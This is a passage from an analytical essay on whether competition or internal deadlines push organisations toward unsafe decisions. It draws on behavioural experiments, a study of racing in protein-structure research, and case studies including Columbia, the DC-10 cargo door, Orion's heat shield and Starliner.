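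A company can have reason to hurry merely because it suspects that a rival is hurrying. In the worked example, suppose the company's only motive for hurrying is fear of falling behind. If it waits, it loses 10 if its rival is hurrying and nothing otherwise. If it hurries, it loses 5 either way. It should therefore hurry if it thinks the chance that its rival is hurrying is more than one in two. If it bears only a tenth of the loss from an accident, hurrying loses it only 0.5, so a chance of just over one in twenty is enough. Nobody has to make this kind of guess about an internal deadline.

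In one respect, stopping an imagined race should be easier than stopping a real one, because it requires only better information, not an agreement with a rival. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is a discouraging example. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would get the bomb first. But Hitler had decided against an all-out effort in June 1942, when his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the American scientists were still right to hurry that year, given how little they knew.

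By November 1944 the Americans had less reason to fear a German bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* reports that Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific side of the Allied investigation into Germany's programme, had concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. The Americans did not test their own bomb until July 1945.

The project had gradually acquired other purposes. *always the target*, from the American research institute IEER, reports that officials had discussed Germany as the first target and apparently rejected it by May 1943, although the scientists did not know this. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat remembered General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat wrote this down some forty years later,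 so the wording is uncertain. But if Groves said anything like it, he was thinking about a new rival before Germany had surrendered.

Rotblat asked to leave once it was clear that Germany had given up on building an atomic bomb. Colleagues who shared his concerns most often stayed because they were curious whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, a serious reason that did not depend on a race. Some agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

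The head of intelligence at Los Alamos, the laboratory building the bomb, forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland.

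## What do studies of competition and of deadlines find?

Experimenters can test the effect of competition on a small scale by giving some people a competitor, leaving others without one and keeping everything else the same. Other researchers look for similar contrasts in large sets of records. Accident investigators cannot compare cases this way to find out what Boeing would have built if Airbus had not existed.

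The studies show that competition can lead people to lower their standards, although the size of the effect differs enormously between settings. Deadlines and targets can do the same without a competitor. None of the studies described here varies both pressures, so they do not show which is stronger.

### Forty-five tests of the same question

Adam Smith thought that markets would civilise people, while Karl Marx expected them to encourage dishonesty. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested whether competition affects moral behaviour by inviting research teams to design online experiments. They picked 50 of the 95 designs at random and ran the 45 whose teams delivered working software. In all, 18,123 people took part, about 400 in each experiment. Participants in each experiment were randomly assigned to a group that competed or one that did not.

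In one design, participants had five minutes to solve as many number puzzles as they could. They reported their own scores and earned 10p for each correct answer. Members of the competing group could earn another 70p by reporting a higher score than a randomly chosen opponent. The researchers knew the true scores, so they could measure cheating. In another design, participants competed at a dull computer task for a £10 prize and then decided how much of 50p to give to charity.

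On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse. Huber and colleagues found a Cohen's *d* of −0.086, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, and researchers usually describe even 0.2 as small. If the scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a random person from the competing group would behave worse than a random person from the other group about 52% of the time.

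Results varied widely across the designs. Competition clearly worsened behaviour in four of them and clearly improved it in one. Chance explains some of this variation, but Huber and colleagues estimated that the true effects also differed, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, or twice the average effect. On that estimate, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three out of ten such experiments. Three features of the designs that they examined, such as whether winning earned money, accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

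These experiments are weak evidence of what happens inside a company, because the participants were competing with strangers for small sums and nobody's career depended on the result. The small average effect is therefore a poor basis for predicting how Boeing's managers would respond to losing American Airlines.

### Old rivals and ordinary competitors

Boeing and Airbus have competed for decades, and people may treat a familiar opponent differently from a stranger. Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016), in *Whatever It Takes to Win*, compared ordinary competitors with what might be called old rivals, opponents with a shared history who are often similar to each other and have met in many close contests.

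Kilduff and colleagues first studied 2,788 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league, between 2002 and 2009. Referees showed an average of 6.03 yellow cards when two teams from the same city met, compared with 4.25 in other matches. Red cards, which are for more serious offences, averaged 0.50 in same-city matches and 0.33 in others. The differences remained after the researchers allowed for the size of the crowd, the closeness of the score, the teams' league positions and how strict each referee usually was. Referees might still be stricter than usual in same-city matches. But many yellow cards are for dangerous tackles, so this evidence is more relevant to safety than evidence about cheating at puzzles.

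In an experiment at Ohio State University, students could send a truthful message to a partner at another university or tell a lie that would probably double their own payment from 40 to 80 cents. The partner was really a computer, and the figures here leave out five students who suspected this. Of the 24 who thought their partner was at the University of Michigan, Ohio State's great rival, 12 lied, compared with 5 of the 41 who thought their partner was at Berkeley or Virginia. The difference is large, but it is based on very few people.

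Kilduff and colleagues then asked 243 adults to think of someone they knew and imagine selling equipment to that person. The sellers already had an offer of $25,000 from somebody else and could mislead the buyer about it. Of those who thought of an old rival, 47% used some form of deception, compared with 25% for an ordinary competitor and 19% for an acquaintance. The difference between a competitor and an acquaintance could have been due to chance, which fits the weak effect Huber and colleagues found among strangers. But on a separate questionnaire, people were somewhat more willing to use dubious tactics against an ordinary competitor than against an acquaintance.

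People who thought of an old rival also cared more about their status and felt that their self-worth depended more on the result. They paid more attention to winning and less to how they won. The money at stake was the same whoever they thought of, so the extra deception probably came from their feelings about the opponent.

Race models explain the pressure to hurry by what each competitor stands to gain or lose. If Kilduff and colleagues are right, part of the pressure from an old rival comes from the decision-maker's own desire to beat that rival, which these models leave out. A rule that slowed both companies would protect each from losing orders, but their managers might still badly want to beat each other. A manager could try to set that desire aside without anyone else's cooperation, but couldn't remove a customer's threat to leave that way.

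A long history can also make competitors more careful. Kilduff and colleagues note that companies that meet in several markets sometimes hold back, because an attack in one market could bring retaliation in another.

Most of this evidence concerns dishonesty, but an organisation in a hurry can also cause a disaster without being dishonest, by taking too large a risk. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) reported that rivalry increased risk-taking in archival records and in a laboratory experiment. The opposite result was plausible, because people who feel threatened might become cautious and fall back on familiar methods.

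### Inspectors who need customers

Competition can also lower standards when nobody is in a hurry. Many governments let private garages test whether cars meet pollution limits. Drivers want their cars to pass, and if a dirty car passes, other people breathe most of its pollution. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied whether competition made the garages more lenient.

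*Customer-Driven Misconduct* uses records of 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 garages. It found that garages with more competitors passed a higher proportion of cars and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which gives them a motive for leniency. However, garages do not open in random places, so comparing areas with many garages to areas with few can mix the effect of competition with other local differences.

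Barahona, Montero and Skorin, in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, followed the same vehicles and inspection garages in Chile over time, using more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. When a competitor opened, the chance that a vehicle would pass at an existing garage rose by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Some of this rise could come from owners repairing their cars, but a new garage nearby gives them no particular reason to do so.

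Giving each area to a single operator lowered the pass rates without making the service worse. Companies could still compete for the right to run the inspections. This is a practical way to remove the pressure that rivals create, but it requires an authority that can decide who enters the market.

The garages were under the same kind of pressure as Boeing in its dealings with Southwest, and more time would not have relieved it.

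### Scientists racing to publish

Research on proteins is a closer comparison with engineering, because scientists decide both how quickly and how carefully to work. They also have good reason to worry about coming second, since Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams beaten to a discovery received 21% fewer citations and were less likely to publish in a top journal. This penalty is still much milder than losing an airline's whole order.

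Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined how this competition affected the quality of 20,434 newly solved protein structures. To find a protein's structure, scientists usually grow crystals of it, fire X-rays at them and build a model that fits the resulting pattern. Growing better crystals and refining the model both take time, so the team has to decide when the result is good enough to submit to the Protein Data Bank, an international archive.

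The archive provides unusually objective measures of quality. Hill and Stein combined three of them: the level of detail the X-rays reveal, how well the model predicts data that the scientists set aside, and how many parts of the protein bend at implausible angles. Scientists cannot improve these scores by exaggerating, because the archive calculates or checks them.

Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team expected, so they estimated each protein's scientific potential by predicting its citations from facts known before anyone solved its structure, such as its type, its species and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of estimated potential with those at the 10th.

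Two teams were over 60% more likely to race to solve the structure of a high-potential protein. Projects typically took 1.8 years from collecting the X-ray data to submitting the structure, and scientists finished those on high-potential proteins about two and a half months sooner. The resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Adjusting for proteins' size and complexity, which might make the important ones harder to solve, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. The gap also remained when Hill and Stein compared projects by the same lead scientist, so it is not simply the result of careless scientists choosing important proteins. Neither check rules out that important proteins are harder to solve in ways the archive does not record.

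### What did scientists do when they had less reason to race?

Hill and Stein's best answer to this objection comes from structural genomics groups, which are large, publicly supported projects that set out to map the whole range of protein shapes. Their scientists had less reason to worry about being first, and they rarely published papers about individual proteins. If important proteins were simply harder, these groups should have had as much trouble with them as ordinary laboratories did.

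The table compares the two kinds of team. The last two rows give the change from a low-potential protein to a high-potential one, calculated from Hill and Stein's estimates.

| | Ordinary laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Structures | 16,215 | 4,219 |
| Share with a published paper | 83% | 19% |
| Share involved in an identified race | 8% | 3% |
| Average time from X-ray data to submission | 1.7 years | 0.6 years |
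| Change in time for high-potential proteins | about 2.5 months shorter | about 2 months longer |
| Change in quality for high-potential proteins | 0.65 standard deviations lower | 0.26 standard deviations lower |

Both kinds of team produced work of similar quality on the least important proteins. On more important proteins, ordinary laboratories worked faster while the genomics groups worked more slowly, and their work differed in quality by about 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein attribute this gap to competition. By that calculation, competition explains roughly 60% of the fall in quality at ordinary laboratories.

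The remaining 40% could be because important proteins are somewhat harder. The genomics groups may also have felt some competition, in which case the estimate of 0.4 is too low. Hill and Stein consider the estimate conservative.

The genomics groups differed from the others in more than their attitude to racing. They generally had larger teams and worked on smaller, simpler proteins. Hill and Stein's method works even if one kind of group is better overall, but it assumes that hidden difficulties increase with a protein's importance in the same way for both. This assumption is plausible but hard to prove.

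The genomics groups also finished much sooner on average, partly because they seldom waited to write a paper. They did not necessarily spend less time on the structures themselves. But their mission was to make results available quickly, and they still did comparatively good work on important proteins. An organisation can apparently value speed without doing careless work, at least when nobody else will take the credit if it needs a little longer.

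### Real races and feared ones

Hill and Stein counted two teams as racing if the losing team had already submitted its structure when the winner's became public. Scientists finished the structures in these races about five months sooner than other structures, but the quality was not measurably worse, which seems to conflict with Hill and Stein's argument.

Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the competition they expect, which actual races measure poorly. A team may rush because it fears a rival that does not exist, or work calmly because it is unaware of a real one. Laboratories now keep their projects secret, so such mistakes should be common.

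To address this problem, Hill and Stein compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses, but they are no more complex on the available measures. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Hill and Stein calculated that this difference in competition corresponded to about two months less work and quality 0.2 standard deviations lower. The calculation assumes that competition alone explains the difference in quality, and the data can support that assumption but not prove it.

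They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined that they had early results for a new project. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on the same project, and others that this was unlikely. Those with a likely competitor planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned fewer checks before submitting the paper, but their score for carefulness was only 3.4% lower. The difference was larger, 5% to 10%, for the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiments.

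A wider survey, with 8,237 complete responses from fields ranging from ecology to optics, gave broadly similar results. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, and their answers may not match what they would actually do. Still, most scientists want to appear careful, so the survey probably understates how many checks they would skip.

The imagined rival had a much larger effect on time than on the number of checks. Scientists may be able to save some time harmlessly, by working longer hours or putting other projects aside, so a month cut from a project because of a competitor doesn't necessarily make it less safe.

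### Can a rushed result be repaired?

Scientists later improved many of the rushed structures, closing about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attributed to racing, but the first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear. Scientists usually had to grow new crystals and start again. Until a better structure appeared, a poor one might be of little use for designing a drug.

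Hill and Stein estimated that this repeated work had cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The upper figure counts every repeated structure, even when the new version was no better, so the lower end is a more convincing estimate of what racing cost. Poor protein models did not kill anyone, and later teams could replace them. Companies that make aircraft or reactors may not get a second attempt, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than these scientists had.

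Structural biologists once had an informal custom that limited competition. When a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other scientists usually left that team to solve the structure. Teams still competed over the uncertain first stage, but the winner had time to do the rest properly. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer unsolved structures remained.

Some journals have tried to reduce the penalty for coming second by promising to treat a paper fairly even if another team has recently published the same result. This does not require the competing scientists to trust each other, because the journals control part of the reward.

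### Hurry and targets without a rival

A 1973 experiment shows how much hurry can matter without a competitor. The psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson asked 40 students at a seminary in Princeton to walk to another building and give a short talk. They told some students they were late, some that they were just on time, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

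Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 45% of those who were on time and 10% of those who were late. Some students were on their way to talk about the parable of the Good Samaritan, but this made no clear difference to whether they helped.

The sample was small, and ignoring a stranger is not the same as approving a faulty part. But stopping would only have kept somebody waiting for a few minutes, so the late students gave way to slight pressure. Some may have felt torn between two duties, and others may have barely taken in what they saw. If hurry narrows people's attention, it may not matter much whether the hurry comes from a rival or an internal deadline.

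Targets can also encourage dishonesty. In 2004 Maurice Schweitzer, Lisa Ordóñez and Bambi Douma reported an experiment in which people made words from sets of letters and then recorded their own scores. People who had missed a specific goal were more likely to exaggerate their scores than people told only to do their best, even when reaching the goal earned them no money. The effect was particularly strong when they had only just missed the goal.

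The experiment's goal was a number of words rather than a date, so it is only indirect evidence about deadlines. It resembles the end of 1983 at Chernobyl, if WISE is right about the director's signature. It also suggests that people may be most tempted to hide a problem when they are nearly finished, even when a short delay might be enough to fix it.

The US Food and Drug Administration has target dates for completing its reviews of new drugs. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved shortly before these dates were more likely to have safety problems later than drugs approved at other times. The agency objected to their data, and they published a correction, so their original figures are unreliable estimates of the size of the effect.

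The timing of an approval is not random either. A drug that keeps reviewers busy until the last moment may be a more difficult case. But the study is useful here because the agency has no competitor that could approve drugs for the American market. The companies waiting for its decisions do have competitors, so rivalry may have helped create the deadlines without threatening the reviewers who had to meet them.

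### Why can these results not be ranked?

These studies do not show that deadlines are more powerful than rivals, because they tested a mild form of competition and a fairly strong form of hurry. Competition for a 70p bonus against a stranger worsened behaviour by less than a tenth of a standard deviation in the 45 online experiments. Hearing that they were already late cut the share of students who helped from 63% to 10%. A researcher could easily get the opposite result by comparing a bitter old rival with a generous deadline.

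The studies also measure different outcomes, including yellow cards, the quality of protein structures and whether students helped. There is no known way to convert one of these into another. Expressing the results in standard deviations would put them on one scale, but they would still measure different things.

Even that scale is unreliable when each pressure has only one study behind it. In the experiments run by Huber and colleagues, the typical result had a standard deviation of about 0.20, counting both chance and the differences between designs. Two designs picked at random would therefore differ by about 0.23 on average, more than twice the average effect of competition, even though both tested the same question. A difference of that size between a study of rivals and a study of deadlines could easily come from how the researchers set up the two studies.

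The effects reported in small published studies may also be exaggerated. The experiment with Ohio State students found an effect of 1.09 standard deviations, about 12 times the average in the online experiments. Old rivals may provoke people that much more than strangers do, but small studies are also easier to publish when their results are dramatic. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by announcing their methods in advance and reporting all 45 results.

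A fair test would vary both pressures in the same experiment, using four groups: one with a rival, one with a tight deadline, one with both and one with neither. The penalty for losing to the rival would have to equal the penalty for missing the deadline, or the experiment would only compare a large penalty with a small one. The puzzle experiment varied only competition. Both groups had the same five minutes but only one had an opponent, so any difference in cheating came from the competition.

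Even this would leave out an organisation's power to move its own deadline, which participants in most experiments lack. Researchers could give one person in each group that power and let the others ask for more time when they noticed a fault. If that person refused more often when an opponent would gain from the delay, the experiment would show much more directly how pressure from a rival differs from pressure from a deadline.

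## Do other accidents fit the pattern?

The MAX, Challenger and Chernobyl cases differed in much more than the kind of pressure on the people involved. Differences that seem to come from having a rival or a production plan may instead come from the differences between airliners and reactors. Comparing accidents that involve similar technology reduces this problem. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, long after it had stopped competing for commercial satellites. Some forty years before Boeing launched the MAX, another American manufacturer raced a rival and sold an airliner with a dangerous door.

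Testing the pattern also requires comparing accidents with decisions to wait. NASA made two such decisions in 2024, one about the heat shield of its Orion spacecraft and one about bringing two astronauts home.

### Columbia and a date in February 2004

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after lift-off, a piece of insulating foam from Columbia's fuel tank hit the shuttle's left wing. Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. By then NASA had no commercial competitor. It was using its other shuttles mostly to build the International Space Station, with Russia and Europe as partners.

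The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA came to focus on 19 February 2004, the planned launch date for Node 2, which would complete the basic American part of the International Space Station. The station was late and over budget, and NASA was effectively on probation with the White House and Congress. If it missed the date, it risked losing their support for enlarging the station later.

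In 2001 planners limited the shuttle to four station flights a year to save money. They then rearranged the missions, and the launch of Node 2 happened to fall on 19 February 2004. Managers thought the date was realistic and assumed they could have more time if they needed it.

Sean O'Keefe had proposed the plan for the station while working at the White House budget office, and he had to carry it out when he became head of NASA. The shuttle and station managers briefed him every month, and usually more than half their slides were about how many spare days remained before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch, like the clocks in Boeing's conference room. Employees found it funny because they didn't believe anyone could meet the date.

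In the summer of 2002 technical problems grounded all the shuttles. The station missions had to fly in a fixed order, so a week's delay to one could delay later ones by months. In September managers moved several flights but kept the launch date for Node 2. By December the schedule had no spare days left, although they had planned work over the holidays, were hiring a third shift and had skipped or deferred some tests they had considered necessary. They told O'Keefe that Node 2 would most likely launch between 19 March and 19 April 2004. The official target stayed the same, so NASA was taking extra risks for a date that its own managers did not expect to meet.

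O'Keefe could probably have moved the date with the White House's agreement, but he left it alone, and staff were reluctant to ask for a change. People further down did not know what would happen if they missed the date, and one employee wondered whether it would mean the end of NASA. Workers told the board that nobody wanted to be the one to say the date was impossible.

### Did the date affect decisions about foam?

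The Node 2 deadline, set in 2001, cannot explain NASA's tolerance of falling foam, which was much older. The shuttle's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew, yet debris damaged more than 300 tiles on the first flight in 1981. Over 113 missions, managers came to see foam as a maintenance problem. This is the normalisation of deviance that Diane Vaughan had described in the Challenger case.

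The date may have influenced NASA's response when the shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam about a foot long in October 2002. The foam came from a ramp near the front of the tank, as did the piece that later hit Columbia. Whenever NASA had noticed foam missing from this ramp before, it had declared an "in-flight anomaly", which was supposed to make engineers solve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. This time managers instead asked for a study by 5 December, although the next shuttle was due to fly on 10 November. They later postponed the study until after Columbia's mission.

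Another reason to keep to the November launch, besides Node 2, was that the shuttle was bringing home a station crew who would otherwise exceed an agreed limit of 180 days in space. At a review on 31 October, managers accepted that it was safe to fly. One argument was the false claim that the ramp's design had not changed since earlier flights. NASA's safety office put the chance of avoiding another such loss at 99%. The board later counted seven losses in the 72 launches with good enough pictures, or about one in ten.

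Linda Ham, who led the team managing Columbia's last flight, had attended that review. During the flight she wrote in an email that its reasoning "was lousy then and still is". Most of her questions about the foam concerned the next mission, which the foam problem might delay. Engineers wanted pictures of Columbia's wing taken in orbit to check for damage, but managers declined to request them.

Senior managers told the board that there had been no undue pressure to meet the Node 2 date, but the workforce disagreed, and the board believed the workforce. The board concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled both foam strikes, which seems about right. Managers who had thought foam harmless for years might have ignored the damage to Columbia even without a deadline. The October decision is more suspicious because they departed from their normal practice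 just as the schedule was running out of slack.

NASA tolerated foam strikes before the Columbia accident much as it had tolerated O-ring damage before Challenger, but only the Challenger accident happened while NASA was competing for commercial launches. An organisation can evidently have this kind of accident without a rival, although the comparison does not show whether a rival would have made things worse.

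Node 2 reached the station in October 2007, more than three and a half years late, and the station programme survived. The delay therefore did less harm than people had feared, though Congress may forgive a delay that follows an accident more readily than one that prevents an accident.

### The DC-10's cargo door

In the late 1960s McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed each began building a wide-body airliner with three engines. McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 and Lockheed's L-1011 were so similar that they competed for the same airlines. The DC-10 first flew in August 1970, 11 weeks before the L-1011, and started carrying passengers about eight months ahead of it.

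The DC-10's cargo doors opened outwards, so in flight the latches had to hold them shut against the air pressure inside. During a ground test in May 1970, a door blew open and part of the cabin floor collapsed, which was alarming because the cables that controlled the tail ran through the floor. McDonnell Douglas changed the door, but a baggage handler could still force the outside handle shut when the latches had not fully closed. In June 1972, a door came off an American Airlines DC-10 over Windsor, Ontario. The floor partly collapsed again, but the crew managed to land with damaged controls.

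Dan Applegate was a senior engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage. Two weeks after the Windsor accident he wrote to his managers that more doors would inevitably come open and that this would usually destroy the aircraft. Convair did not pass on his warning, partly because it feared having to pay for the changes. Thiokol's managers were similarly anxious about their customer when they overruled their engineers before the Challenger launch.

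FAA staff had prepared a mandatory order to modify the doors. The head of the FAA, John Shaffer, instead let McDonnell Douglas ask airlines to make the changes voluntarily. In March 1974 a door came off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and all 346 people on board died, the same number as in the two MAX crashes combined. Factory records listed the latest modifications to that door as done before delivery, but workers had not made them.

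The race may help explain why McDonnell Douglas did not redesign the door and floor after the test in May 1970, when the first flight was three months away. It is a weaker explanation for what happened in the 21 months between Windsor and Paris, since the DC-10 was already in service. But a public order from the FAA would have helped Lockheed's sales staff. If that worried McDonnell Douglas, competition was threatening its reputation more than its schedule, and extra time would not have removed the threat.

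Lockheed had at least as much reason to hurry, because it was behind and its engine maker, Rolls-Royce, had gone bankrupt in February 1971. Yet no L-1011 crashed because it lost a cargo door. Companies in the same race could evidently make very different engineering choices, so the race can't fully explain the cargo door failure on McDonnell Douglas's DC-10. In 1975 the FAA required manufacturers of wide-body jets to make their floors survive a sudden hole in the fuselage. The rule applied to both companies, so neither could gain an advantage by leaving its floor unchanged.

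### Orion's heat shield and the race with China

Orion, the capsule in which NASA plans to send astronauts back towards the Moon, made its first trip there without a crew in 2022, on the Artemis I mission. When it returned, engineers found that its heat shield had cracked and lost material. Lausson (2026), in *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes*, counts 103 damaged areas. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and come down again, a path that makes landings more accurate. Ground tests showed that this path had let gas build up inside the shield until it fractured, according to Live Science's *Artemis II heat shield aced its blistering reentry, ghostly underwater photo reveals*.

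In December 2024 NASA delayed Artemis II, the program's first crewed flight, from September 2025 to April 2026, partly because of the heat shield. When he announced the delay, Bill Nelson, then the head of NASA, pointed out that the Moon landing planned for 2027 would still be well ahead of China's target of 2030. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a comfortable lead can take more precautions. Nelson seems to have reasoned similarly, and he might have found the delay harder to accept if China had been planning to land in 2027.

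Replacing Orion's heat shield would have delayed the flight much longer, so NASA kept the shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere. Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who flew on the first shuttle mission after Columbia, argued publicly that NASA did not understand the damage well enough to risk a crew.

Artemis II splashed down on 10 April 2026, less than three miles from its target (NASA, 2026). In October, further analysis by NASA (2026) confirmed that the heat shield had performed as expected. Lausson reports nine damaged areas. NASA had already decided to modify the shield for later flights, according to WFTV, a Florida television station.

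The reduction in damage is better evidence that NASA was right than the safe landing, since every earlier shuttle that lost foam from the same ramp also returned safely. Engineers had said that a different path would protect the shield, and the number of damaged areas fell by 91%. Nobody knows whether the crew would have died on the original path, so it is impossible to say how much the delay achieved.

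### Bringing Starliner home empty

In 2014 NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the space station. It wanted the two companies to compete, and it wanted a spare spacecraft in case one was out of action. SpaceX began flying crews in 2020. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, did not carry anyone until 5 June 2024, when Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams set off on a test flight of about eight days. As Starliner approached the station, five of its thrusters failed, and for a time the crew could not fully control it. Four of the thrusters recovered and Starliner docked.

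On 24 August NASA announced that Starliner would return without them. NASA (2024) explained that a crewed return did not meet its safety requirements because of uncertainty about the thrusters and a lack of agreement among experts. Nelson said the losses of Challenger and Columbia had influenced the decision, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA* (2024) reported. As a congressman, he had flown on the last mission before Challenger's. Ken Bowersox, NASA's head of space operations, had been living on the station when Columbia was lost.

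NASA could wait because SpaceX was able to bring Wilmore and Williams home. NASA launched the next SpaceX capsule with two empty seats for them, so two other astronauts lost their places. Wilmore and Williams returned in March 2025, more than eight months later than planned. Starliner had to leave before the SpaceX capsule launched, to free a docking port, and NASA postponed that launch by a few weeks while it decided.

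SpaceX was Boeing's rival, but it also gave NASA a second supplier, which made delays much less disruptive. If only one spacecraft had been available, the crew would have faced a far harder choice.

NASA was sensible to bring Starliner home without Wilmore and Williams, even though they would probably have survived the trip. The capsule landed safely in September 2024, but another thruster failed on the way down. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the later investigation's finding that one more failure affecting the same control axis would have killed a crew.

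### Why had NASA launched Starliner at all?

That investigation, which NASA released in February 2026, is much less flattering about the years before the flight. NASASpaceflight (2026) reported that Starliner's more than thirty scheduled launch attempts caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". The Space Review notes that, over five years, the programme spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. The power to move a deadline therefore relieves less pressure than it seems to. If managers keep postponing a launch a little at a time, their staff may spend years working as though it is close.

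Thrusters also failed on both of Starliner's earlier flights, which carried no crew. NASA accepted the risk of more failures without solving the underlying overheating problem. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges* blames NASA for trusting Boeing's experience too much and accepting its unrealistic schedules.

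A different pressure came from NASA's wish for two suppliers. NASA feared that SpaceX would end up without a competitor, rather than that NASA itself would lose to one. It admitted that wanting two suppliers had influenced engineering and operational decisions, especially during and just after the Starliner mission. Witnesses described a belief that the programme's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. SpaceQ (2026) quotes the investigators' conclusion that the programme's culture "prioritized provider success over technical rigor". NASA wanted a second spacecraft partly for safety, but took risks with a crew to get one.

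The same programme had accepted a known risk before the launch but refused one in August, when the danger was obvious and there was another way home. The August decision also involved people outside the programme. NASA polled the programme, the agency's independent safety, engineering and medical authorities, and the directors of four field centres, and all of them favoured an empty return.

The process was less smooth than the unanimous vote suggests. People interviewed for the investigation remembered yelling in meetings. Some felt they had to prove Starliner unsafe when Boeing should have had to prove it safe, just as Robert Lund had felt at Thiokol the night before the Challenger launch. But NASA's leaders chose to wait because the experts could not agree. The people who approved the Challenger launch had not known that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

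### Why do investigators nearly always find pressure?

Investigators usually start with a failure and look backwards for its causes. Most large engineering projects have a schedule, and most schedules are tight at some point, so investigators will usually find some pressure whether or not it caused the accident.

Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 projects are under schedule pressure, and that one in a hundred projects ends in an accident, with or without pressure. Investigators would study ten accidents and find schedule pressure in eight of them, even though it had not raised the risk. To learn whether pressure was linked to accidents, they would also need to know how common it was among the projects that ended safely. If only half of the safe projects had been under pressure, projects under pressure would have had roughly four times the accident risk of the others.

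Rivalry has the same problem. Nearly every manufacturer of large airliners has had a competitor, so almost any airliner accident caused by a design fault will involve a company with a rival, whether or not the rivalry contributed to the fault. Chernobyl's operator had no rivals, but it would be just as misleading to conclude that a lack of competition makes reactors dangerous.

People also judge the same behaviour differently once they know how things turned out. A tight schedule looks reckless after a crash, but even the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought that ambitious schedules were often a sign of a healthy organisation.

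Apollo 8 was a rushed project that went well. In August 1968 NASA began planning to send it around the Moon that December, partly because the lunar lander was late and partly because the Soviet Union might get a crew there first. Nobody had yet flown on the Saturn V rocket, and two of its engines had shut down early on its previous flight. The crew came home safely, and people remember the mission as bold. If they had died, a commission would have found a rival, a national deadline and a rocket with a history of engine trouble.

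### What would a fair sample need?

Researchers would have to choose the projects before knowing how they ended. They could list every new airliner or every crewed launch over several decades, and record who the rivals were, what the deadlines were and who could change them. The list would also have to include projects that managers delayed or cancelled. The information should come from documents written at the time, because witnesses' memories change after an accident. Ideally, the people classifying the pressure would not know each project's outcome.

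The greatest difficulty is that accidents are rare. Suppose one project in a hundred fails with only an internal deadline, and two in a hundred fail with a rival. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 2,300 projects of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Engineers have developed far fewer new airliners and spacecraft than that.

Researchers could count something more common than accidents, such as how often managers approved a launch with a known safety problem still unsolved. If this happened in 10% of projects of one kind and 20% of the other, about 200 of each would be enough to detect the difference. NASA's shuttle files contain such cases, including the first launch with a foam anomaly still open, in March 1992. But the shuttle missions all share NASA's habits and leaders, so 200 of them would provide less evidence than 200 separate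 projects.

Near misses would also help, if organisations recorded them reliably. NASA did not classify the Starliner flight as a serious mishap until February 2026, and NASASpaceflight reported that concern for the programme's reputation had influenced the original decision not to do so. The pressure that researchers want to study can therefore keep cases out of their data.

Artemis II and Starliner are well known partly because NASA waited, so adding them to a list of disasters does not make it a fair sample. The list can still rule out simple explanations, because disasters happened with and without a rival, and NASA delayed Artemis II even though it had one. In almost every case, somebody could have moved the date.

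| Case | Rival | Internal deadline | Who could move the date? | Was a warning heard? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1970–74 | Lockheed | First flight and deliveries | McDonnell Douglas, at some risk to sales | No: Convair kept Applegate's memo to itself | 346 killed near Paris |
| Chernobyl, 1983–86 | None | Unit 4's start-up; later, a test during a shutdown | The Soviet state; plant managers for the test | No: designers left a known fault in place | Reactor destroyed |
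| Challenger, 1986 | Arianespace, a minor influence | Planned flight rate | NASA | No: objections did not reach the top | Seven killed |
| Columbia, 2003 | None | Node 2 launch | Head of NASA, with the White House | No: managers declined to request pictures | Seven killed |
| 737 MAX, 2011–19 | Airbus | Development and delivery schedule | Boeing, at the risk of losing orders | No: Boeing did not adequately change the design | 346 killed in two crashes |
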